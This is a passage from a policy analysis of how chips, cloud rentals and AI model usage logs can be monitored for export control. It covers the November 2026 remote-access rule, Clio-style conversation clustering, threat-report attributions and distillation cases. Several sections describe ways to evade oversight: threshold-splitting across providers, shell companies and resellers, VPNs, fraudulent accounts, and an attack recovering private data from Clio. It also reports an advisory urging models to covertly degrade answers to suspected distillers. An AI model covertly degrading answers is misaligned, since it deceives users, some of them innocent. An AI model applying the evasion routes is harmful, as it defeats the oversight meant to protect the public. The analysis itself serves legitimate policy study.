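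Supporters are right that the Act would not require a kill switch. But the June text does not forbid one, and it leaves the department's other export control powers as they are, so it probably wouldn't stop a future administration from trying to impose one under another law.

The technical part of their reply is stronger. In a ping, a server sends a chip a number to sign and measures how long the response takes. Neither step gives anyone control over the chip or access to the customer's data. But the firmware would contain new code that responds to outside messages, and a mistake in that code could give attackers a way in. The bill would address this risk by requiring the department's later assessments to consider whether stronger mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities.

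Distrust is harder to deal with. China's regulator summoned Nvidia when the Chip Security Act was only a bill, so it wasn't reacting to tracking that the Act required. It may have had other motives too, such as encouraging Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. But the suspicion has some basis. The IAPS paper suggests that regulators might eventually combine location checks with mechanisms that lock chips remotely or slow them down, although it treats these as separate from the checks it proposes. Foreign customers also saw in June 2026 how quickly an American order could cut them off from Anthropic's models.

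A foreign buyer can't confirm from an American law that a chip has no kill switch. A report by independent experts who had examined the firmware would be more persuasive, but the June text doesn't require chip companies to allow such an examination.

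## Cloud providers' records of who rents computing power

A rented chip stays at the location listed in its licence and shipping papers, so inspections and location tests cannot show who is using it. The company that rents out the chip holds the records that link it to its user.

Several of the known renters are Chinese technology companies. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, adds that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

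These deals were legal at the time. BIS had advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies could therefore rent access to chips they could not buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that used Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud services and other third parties.

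### What a provider knows about its customers

To bill customers, cloud providers must measure how much computing power each one uses. They therefore have better usage figures than any outside analyst, but they know much less about who their customers really are.

| Record | What a monitor can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The tenant's name and address, the length of the lease | Who ultimately owns the tenant |
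| Payments | Which account paid, and how much | Who supplied the money |
| Chips reserved and hours used | The most calculation the tenant can have done | What it calculated |
| Network traffic | Which addresses connected, and how much data they moved | The data itself, if encrypted, and the user's real location if a private network hides it |
| Power draw | When the chips worked hard, and whether they did so together | Which model they were running, and for what purpose |

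If American providers published the third row, analysts would no longer have to guess how much of their capacity Chinese firms rent.

Not every provider has all five records. A co-location operator rents out space, power and cooling for its customers' servers, and may have little more than a contract, a bank transfer and electricity meter readings. Tan cites a forecast that co-location will grow 42 per cent faster in Southeast Asia than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. If the forecast is right, more of the region's chips will be in the buildings of operators that may have few of these records.

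Cloud companies that operate their own servers have the technical means to monitor what customers run, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect customers' privacy.

### Telling training from other work

A provider can get some indication of whether a customer is training or running a model without reading the customer's data. Training a large model uses thousands of chips, which each process a share of the data and then exchange results before any of them can start the next step. This produces heavy traffic between the chips and makes power use rise and fall across the whole cluster. A training run can last for weeks with little traffic to the outside world. A finished model that answers users' questions typically runs on small groups of chips, and its traffic comes from outside and follows the users' working day.

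Much real work falls between these cases. Developers now train models partly by having them generate and score huge numbers of answers, which looks much like ordinary use. Adapting an existing model looks like training on a smaller scale. A customer trying to mislead the provider can also split a job into pieces or run filler work on idle chips. Scher and Thiergart doubted that outsiders could classify a well-resourced state's work from power measurements. A provider has more information than they assumed, but it would face the same problem if the customer tried to deceive it.

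Even a good classifier would flag more customers wrongly than correctly, because few customers train large models. Suppose that 20 of a provider's 1,000 biggest customers do. If the classifier recognises 95 per cent of training runs and mistakes 5 per cent of other work for training, it will flag 19 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980. Only 28 per cent of the flagged customers would be training a large model. The flags would still be useful, since the provider could question 68 customers much more easily than 1,000.

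### The rule of November 2026

The US government has mostly avoided this problem by regulating according to who the customer is and how much it rents. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the Treasury Secretary had said the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. The government also skipped the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

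The rule controls the chips rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the chips are for a data centre that will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed group, which the regulations call Country Group D:5, has more than 20 members, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The rule covers data centres "wherever located" and is aimed at those outside these countries, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres inside them. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

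**The threshold.** Computing power is significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which means the TPP of all the chips added together. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A customer could therefore use 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. A B200 counts for about 2.5 H100s, so about 300 B200s are enough to cross it. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to roughly 50 times the threshold, and INF Tech's 2,300 chips, if they are also B200s, come to seven or eight times.

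This is a low threshold for a rule meant to stop Chinese firms from training advanced models. In a year, 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top 8-bit speed would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, which takes far fewer chips, and a low threshold makes more sense for that.

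The threshold is based on computing speed, regardless of how long a customer rents the chips. A company that rents 5,000 H100s for one month is far above it, while one that rents 700 for a year is below it, even though the second company gets 68 per cent more computation.

The rule adds up the computing power in "linked" data centres, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

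The duty depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction, and US export law defines knowledge broadly. Exporters and data centres must also investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A server maker that sells to a data centre in Johor therefore has to ask about the data centre's tenants, whom it has probably never dealt with.

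If a data centre takes on a Chinese tenant after the chips arrive, the rule requires its owner or operator to get a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. The rule also covers foreign-made servers. Normally a foreign product can fall outside US controls if its American content is small enough, but Morrison Foerster says companies cannot rely on that exception here.

Data centres already supplying such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, so an operator that applies after 17 December 2026 may well miss the deadline. Some of the affected contracts run for five to seven years.

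Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent can still receive chips there without a licence if the transactions are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that these companies must file monthly reports themselves, while Morrison Foerster writes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report. Either way, BIS receives regular reports on chips going to American companies and licence applications for the rest.

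A provider would still need to classify workloads to apply the exemption for commercial recommender systems. ByteDance uses these systems to choose videos for TikTok users, but it also trains language models, and it could switch the same chips from one task to the other overnight.

### Hard cases

The Shanghai company renting 500 chips in Malaysia can keep doing so without anyone needing a licence for remote access if the chips are H100s, which total 7.9 million TPP. If they are B200s, they total almost 20 million TPP, and the data centre needs that licence by February. In either case, a Malaysian-owned data centre would need a licence for any new advanced chips, because Malaysia is one of the five countries.

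The rule handles subsidiaries most easily. If a Singapore company is a unit of Alibaba, its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and the provider can usually establish that from company registers and accounts. The wording may cover more companies than intended. Taken literally, it includes the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker, because the subsidiary itself has its headquarters in China.

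Shell companies are much harder to detect. If a new Singapore firm with a local director and a nominee shareholder rents 2,000 H100s for a customer in Shenzhen, the arrangement needs a licence, because the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. But the provider has to obtain one only if it knows about the Shenzhen customer, or if the signs are strong enough that it should know. A six-month-old company with no staff and a very large budget is such a sign. A real Singapore software firm that rents twice what it needs and passes on the rest would stand out far less. Providers must also check for ownership by persons in the listed countries, but the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore firm whose Chinese founders own it personally would therefore attract attention but might not need a licence.

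Resellers come between the provider and the user. The rule covers indirect access, so a data centre can't rely on its own tenant being a Malaysian broker. But it may have trouble finding out who the broker's customers are, because the broker has commercial reasons to keep its customer list private. The data centre could make seeing the list, or having a right to audit it, a condition of the lease. Otherwise, its records will accurately show 3,000 chips rented to one Malaysian company, but will be of little use to a monitor trying to find out who uses them.

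The hardest case is a customer that stays just under the threshold, because it doesn't have to lie. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, giving it 3,000 chips, nearly four times the threshold, while each provider saw a customer that needs no licence. The rule counts chips in linked data centres together, but these centres aren't linked in the ordinary sense, though they might count as linked if the customer connected them for one training run. Training across distant sites is slower and more difficult, but the company could easily run a finished model at all four. Only someone with all four providers' records could find the total, and the rule doesn't create a central register of customers below the threshold.

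It is also unclear how the threshold applies when one data centre has several Chinese customers. Wiley describes it as covering computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". A data centre could supply ten Chinese customers with 700 H100s each without a licence if the threshold applies to each customer separately, but it would be far over the limit if the threshold applies to their combined total. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and how it aggregates computing power. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

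### Two other schemes

The United States has considered covering cloud providers in two other ways. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The proposal was mainly a way to collect information, and customers would not have needed a licence. The department had not finalised it when the Biden administration left office in January 2025, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

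The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips as it regulates exports. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and the House passed the current version in January 2026. Its Senate counterpart has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate hasn't passed it, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among forthcoming laws on 4 December.

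| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Mainly with American providers | Outside the United States | Anywhere, including the United States |
| Which customers | All foreign customers | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the listed countries | For BIS to decide |
| Main duty | Identify customers, report large training runs | Investigate customers, get a licence above the threshold | None until BIS writes regulations |
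| Status | Not final by January 2025 | In force | Passed by the House |

The bill would fill a large gap. BIS can't use its export powers to control a sale of chips to a company operating in the United States, even one with a Chinese parent. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A firm that loses its chips in Malaysia could therefore legally look for replacements in Texas. Tan thinks Chinese firms have so far preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. If he is right, such a move would give Chinese firms more access to American chips but also expose their computing to American subpoenas.

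### Objections and replies

Data centre operators can reasonably complain that they signed long leases with Chinese tenants when BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power needed no licence. Morrison Foerster says there are now "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of those arrangements. BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones. That is reasonable as policy, because a ban on selling a chip achieves less if the same customer can rent it, but it doesn't answer the operators' complaint about leases they had already signed.

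Providers also object that they will lose business to competitors with Chinese chips. Foreign data centres have to pay for the checks and turn some customers away, and they could avoid both by buying from Huawei. Tan takes this seriously as a long-term risk for American influence in Southeast Asia. The short-term threat is smaller because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export.

The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues more broadly that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably limit innovation in the United States as well as in rival countries. The Act's effect would depend heavily on the regulations that followed. A threshold like the one in the November rule would spare nearly all ordinary cloud customers, while a requirement to check every foreign user would not.

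Another objection is that controls could deprive the US government of intelligence. While Chinese companies rent from American providers, the government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information about them. It would lose those records if the companies moved to Huawei chips in China. Supporters of controls reply that preventing a rival from training a better model is more valuable than watching it do so. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the records are worth, because the agencies that use them don't say. The objection is also weaker for Southeast Asia, where many providers are not American and may not have asked who their customers were until the rule made them.

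The rule seems to have changed companies' behaviour before BIS has had time to enforce it. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Banks have reportedly frozen loans for related projects, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Those sales could make monitoring harder for a while, because each one moves chips away from an owner whose tenants were at least partly known.

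## AI companies' records of who uses their models and for what

A data centre that rents chips to the Shanghai logistics company can measure how heavily the chips are used, but not whether the company is using them to plan lorry routes. If the company's staff put the same problem to a hosted model instead, the model's owner would have their questions and the model's answers. No other monitor has such direct evidence of a user's purpose. But the owner's staff can't read all of the millions of messages people send each day, and they have good reason not to try, because many are about people's health or their employers' business.

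### Sorting conversations without reading them

Anthropic uses models to read conversations with Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that produces statistics from these conversations in six steps.

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups them into clusters. It assigns each answer to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
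3. The software drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information.
6. The software arranges the clusters, often thousands of them, into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

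To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Sorting 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

One cluster they found in real use covered transport systems and traffic flow, including route planning. The logistics company's questions would fit there, but nobody reading the cluster's description could tell that the company had asked them. The minimum group sizes are meant to prevent such identification, and Tamkin and colleagues count anything that identifies a 15-person business as private. The statistics in their paper also exclude business customers. They are good evidence of what people use Claude for but, by design, can't be used to find out what a particular organisation does with it.

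When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read the conversations that look suspicious. Anthropic has used this process to find a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke its rules, and accounts reselling access to Claude.

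Clio's privacy protections may be weaker than they first appeared. Tamkin and colleagues found no cluster with private data in an audit of 5,000 conversations. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of their artificial test chats. Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies on it. Auditors hired for the pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors assumed too weak an attacker.

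### Use by country

The 2024 version of Clio did not support analysis by geography. Anthropic added countries in the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. For each country it calculates:

usage index = share of worldwide Claude use ÷ share of the world's working-age population

A country with 2 per cent of use and 0.5 per cent of working-age people scores 4, meaning four times as much use as its population would suggest. The edition covers more than 150 countries. Anthropic gives Singapore a score of 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia has 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. It ranks the United States first in total use, with 21.6 per cent, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. India ranks second in total use but is far below average per head because its population is so large.

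Small countries' scores are sensitive to users who hide their location. Suppose a country has 0.1 per cent of the world's working-age people and 0.4 per cent of Claude use, so its index is 4. If a quarter of that use comes from people abroad who connect through servers there, the correct index is 3. Singapore's high score could partly reflect such traffic, since Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China and some of them go through intermediaries. Singapore's high income probably explains more of it, because the index rises strongly with income across countries.

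A later edition, published in January 2026, gives a monitor more information about purpose. Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025. The questions covered whether the user wanted help with work, education or personal matters, how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. Unlike the original Clio study, this edition included some traffic from software that calls Claude directly, which is how many businesses use it.

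Microsoft tries to count the people who use AI products from many companies, rather than the messages they send. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 per cent. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1 per cent, and the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 per cent.

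The US can come first in Anthropic's total and 21st in Microsoft's ranking without either company being wrong, because Anthropic measures the volume of use and Microsoft measures the share of working-age people who use AI. Suppose two countries have 100 working-age people each. In one, 60 people ask a model one question a week. In the other, 30 people ask 20 questions each. The first country ranks well ahead on Microsoft's measure, 60 per cent to 30, although the second asks ten times as many questions. The volume of use is more relevant to a monitor interested in how much a country gets done with AI, though Anthropic measures it only for its own models.

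Microsoft also has to extrapolate, scaling up anonymised data from its own platforms to the population aged 15 to 64, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Our World in Data's earlier version of the chart, *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), lists gaps in the data. Countries with too little data get a regional average. The measure covers only selected websites and apps, so it misses AI built into office software and company systems. Coverage is especially thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, which are among the countries that export officials most want to know about.

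National statistics offices measure adoption by surveying people or businesses, and their figures often differ from those based on usage data. Much of the difference comes from what is being counted. If a country has 100 firms and only the ten largest use AI, a survey of firms gives an adoption rate of 10 per cent. If those ten firms employ 60 per cent of all workers, weighting by employment gives a rate of 60 per cent. The share of workers who personally use AI could be lower or higher than either figure, because some staff at the ten firms never use it and some staff elsewhere use private accounts without telling their employer.

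Surveys also depend on what respondents know and remember. A manager may not realise that the firm's accounting software contains a language model, and someone who tried a chatbot in January may answer no to a question about the past fortnight. But surveys can reach people whose devices send no data to Microsoft, and they can cover any product. An analyst comparing two countries should use the same source for both, because a gap between a survey figure and a usage figure could be entirely due to method.

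### Investigating accounts

Country statistics can't identify an operator, so AI companies investigate suspicious accounts separately. They compare an account's requests with its sign-up details, payment records and network addresses, then look for outside evidence, such as websites or social media posts that match text from the account. Linking several accounts to one operator is usually easier than finding out who employs the operator.

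The companies' wording reflects this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes the firmest attribution, to the Chinese state, and later attributions have mostly been more cautious.

| Operation | Disclosed by | Where the operators were | Who was behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about thirty organisations | Anthropic, November 2025 | China | A state-sponsored group, with high confidence |
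| Promotion of a supposed think tank in Israel | OpenAI, August 2026 | "Very likely" Russia | Not established |
| Espionage against Ukrainian and other European bodies | Anthropic, September 2026 | A Russian-speaking operator, location not given | "Consistent with" reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard |
| Influence campaign in Latin America | OpenAI, October 2026 | Apparently Russia | Possible link to an organisation called Politology or La Compania |
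| Articles by invented journalists | OpenAI, October 2026 | Apparently Iran | Unidentified, possibly a firm for hire |

OpenAI published its newest cases on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and appeared to be in Russia, though they used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's real network address. Iranian operators wrote mostly in Persian, also through VPNs, and placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented names.

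Language alone is weak evidence, since Russian speakers live in many countries and an operator can write in someone else's language. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors about what they had achieved. Those reports were more revealing than the operators' language because they gave OpenAI an account of the whole campaign, including the parts that involved no AI.

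NPR adds that the operators sometimes took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore had to check their claims against outside evidence. For instance, the operators wrote that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and a Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event. A usage log reliably records what somebody typed, but an employee who exaggerates his work to his boss can just as easily mislead the AI company reading the log.

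In a similar case from February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider covert effort against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI judged that effort to be large and sustained. The user's account thus provided evidence of the wider effort, even though most of it ran elsewhere.

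OpenAI was more explicit about the limits of its knowledge in August. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community, to Russia, and finds that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. A few real people in Israel also seemed to have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI writes that it can't determine how they were connected to the operators. An intelligence service might be able to find out, but a company with only its own logs and the public internet often can't.

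Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its newest threat report, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One is a Russian espionage case in which an operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The report describes the activity as "consistent with" Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This is a weaker claim than saying the group carried out the activity, because another Russian group with similar targets might fit the same evidence.

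AI has made attribution harder. Investigators used to treat skilled work as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic no longer considers this reliable because models now give lone criminals some of the same abilities. Account records can also mislead. In one case, criminals spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the customer being billed was not the one using the model.

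The same investigation found direct evidence that people in China, Russia and Yemen used Claude to develop software for weapons or to support weapons programmes, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic could identify the purpose because the users had described the task. A user who disguised the work as civilian drone research would have been much harder to catch.

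### Distillation cases

A company's logs also contain the main evidence of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Two further disclosures concern Alibaba.

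| Accused company | Disclosed | Accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June 2026 | About 25,000 | Nearly 29 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | September 2026 | More than 3,500 | More than 151 million |

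The June figures come from a letter to US senators, summarised in ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). The June and September exchange counts differ, but both can be right. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the second is also correct, at least 122 million exchanges arrived in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, which fits the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Reuters reports. Either the traffic more than tripled after Anthropic had started counting it, which would suggest that blocking accounts did little good, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The drop in accounts is harder to explain, unless the 3,500 were only those active at the peak.

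Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with high confidence. It relied on network addresses and details attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced some of the details to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model, so the timing is supporting evidence at most. The staff details are more persuasive, though Anthropic hasn't published them.

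US agencies have since made similar accusations. In a joint advisory on distillation published in September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies described distillation from OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Anthropic's. The advisory is some corroboration, but the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own logs.

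The advisory also contains at least one mistake about dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025.

The accused companies could accept the exchange counts and still dispute the charge, because distillation is a common and legitimate technique, as Anthropic acknowledges, and developers routinely use it on their own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic complains that the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment in September.

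Exchange counts are also a poor measure of how much ability a company gained. The logs can record an account's requests, but not which answers its owner later used for training. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax also used Claude's coding tool for ordinary software development, so some of its traffic may have been unrelated to distillation. DeepSeek sent only about 1 per cent of the exchanges in the February cases, but it used some of them to have Claude grade other answers, which could be more useful per exchange than routine coding help.

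According to Reuters, Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used its answers as training data. If so, some people who typed questions into Moonshot's Kimi chatbot were using Claude without knowing it, and Anthropic's logs contain their questions but not their accounts.

### Who may open an account

Anthropic wrote in February that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Singapore subsidiary of the Shanghai logistics company therefore couldn't buy access to Claude, even to plan lorry routes in Malaysia. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. These are company rules that go further than the law in some cases, and the companies can change them when they like.

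The restrictions on location and ownership need different evidence. A company can enforce a location rule automatically by comparing network addresses with payment details, though a customer with a VPN and a foreign bank card may get around it. To check ownership, someone has to read company registers and trace the chain of shareholders upwards, which is practical for a business customer with a large contract but not for millions of people paying a small monthly fee.

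A passport check can show that an account belongs to a certain person, but not whether she works for a banned company or is using the account for her employer. The check would still make fraud harder, since someone who wants 25,000 accounts would need 25,000 plausible identities. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it found were the most common routes to fraudulent accounts. But genuine students and new companies have fewer documents to show than established firms.

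Resellers avoid most of these checks because they stand between the AI company and the user. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of such intermediaries, known as "transfer stations". They also describe aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service and automatically hide details about the user. Not all buyers are hostile, and many may simply live in a country where the model isn't on sale.

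Anthropic also sells access through other companies' cloud platforms, and the distillers used these platforms too. When the cloud company signs up the customer, it has the identity and billing records, while the developer may know much less. The two companies would have to share information to connect a customer's name with a pattern of requests.

### Finding a few hostile users among many

Automatic detectors can search far more conversations than people can, but most of their alarms will be false, as with location tests for chips. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, of whom 12,000 (1 in 100,000) are hostile. A detector that catches every hostile user but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent users will flag about 1.2 million people, only about 1 per cent of them hostile. Reviewing each case for ten minutes would take about 200,000 hours, more than 100 years of full-time work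 for one person.

A second detector could reduce the number of innocent users flagged. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those the first had flagged, about 12,000 would remain, and up to half of all users flagged by both would be hostile. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers tended to wrongly flag the same kinds of harmless material, including job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. A security engineer who triggers one detector is likely to trigger another trained on similar examples.

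Investigators therefore do better when they look for groups of accounts. One person asking Claude to analyse data is not suspicious, but hundreds of accounts are if they share payment methods and send near-identical requests at coordinated times. This approach still produces false alarms, such as when a thousand students with the same homework send very similar questions from one university network on the same evening.

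How strong the evidence against a user needs to be should depend on the consequences of a mistake. An innocent user whose account is closed knows about it and can complain. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. A business wrongly suspected of distillation could then be making decisions based on worse answers without knowing it.

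Rare misuse is also easy to miss. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for detecting a single extreme case. It also can't prove that something isn't happening. Conversations from a group of five people using Claude for weapons research might never form a cluster that an analyst would notice, even with the minimum cluster sizes switched off.

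### Gaps in the logs and in what companies publish

Some customers leave few records. Anthropic excludes certain trusted organisations from Clio because they have "Zero Retention" agreements, under which it does not keep their requests. Law firms and hospitals have obvious reasons to want such terms, but the developer must then rely on what it learned about the customer at the start. Governments can also run models on closed systems whose logs the developer never receives, which may be true of some military uses of Claude.

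Outsiders know only what the companies disclose. Anthropic describes its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse". An analyst therefore can't conclude from the number of cases in such reports that Russia misuses AI more than, say, Brazil. Companies may look harder for operators from countries that already worry them. They may also leave out cases that would embarrass them or reveal how they detect abuse.

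Anthropic's commercial and political interests are a further reason for caution. The companies it accuses of distillation are its competitors, and it uses the February cases to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. That doesn't make the accusations false, and the details about individual staff would be strange to invent, but outsiders can't check the accusations without the logs. The researchers admitted to Anthropic Insights can study summaries of use, which would help to test claims about countries and tasks but not claims about who was behind a particular account.

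Banning an operator can also stop the company from seeing what the operator does. The Russian and Iranian groups lost their ChatGPT accounts in October, but they could switch to another company's service or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no vendor logs their requests.

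## Traces left by models that anyone can download

The French model that the Shanghai logistics company runs in Malaysia is open-weight, so once the company has the files, it can retrain the model on its own delivery records, copy it to every machine it rents and give it to a sister firm without contacting the developer again. It can also run the model without an internet connection.

The US government has used a Chinese model in much the same way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the leading open-weight model of June 2026 for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. Because CAISI sent no requests to Z.ai, the Chinese developer could not watch it test how well the model writes software exploits.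 A hostile intelligence service could use an American open-weight model just as privately.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading closed ones. The newest is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It ranks first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which scores models on real users' tasks (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later found GLM-5.2 roughly level with an OpenAI model released six months earlier.

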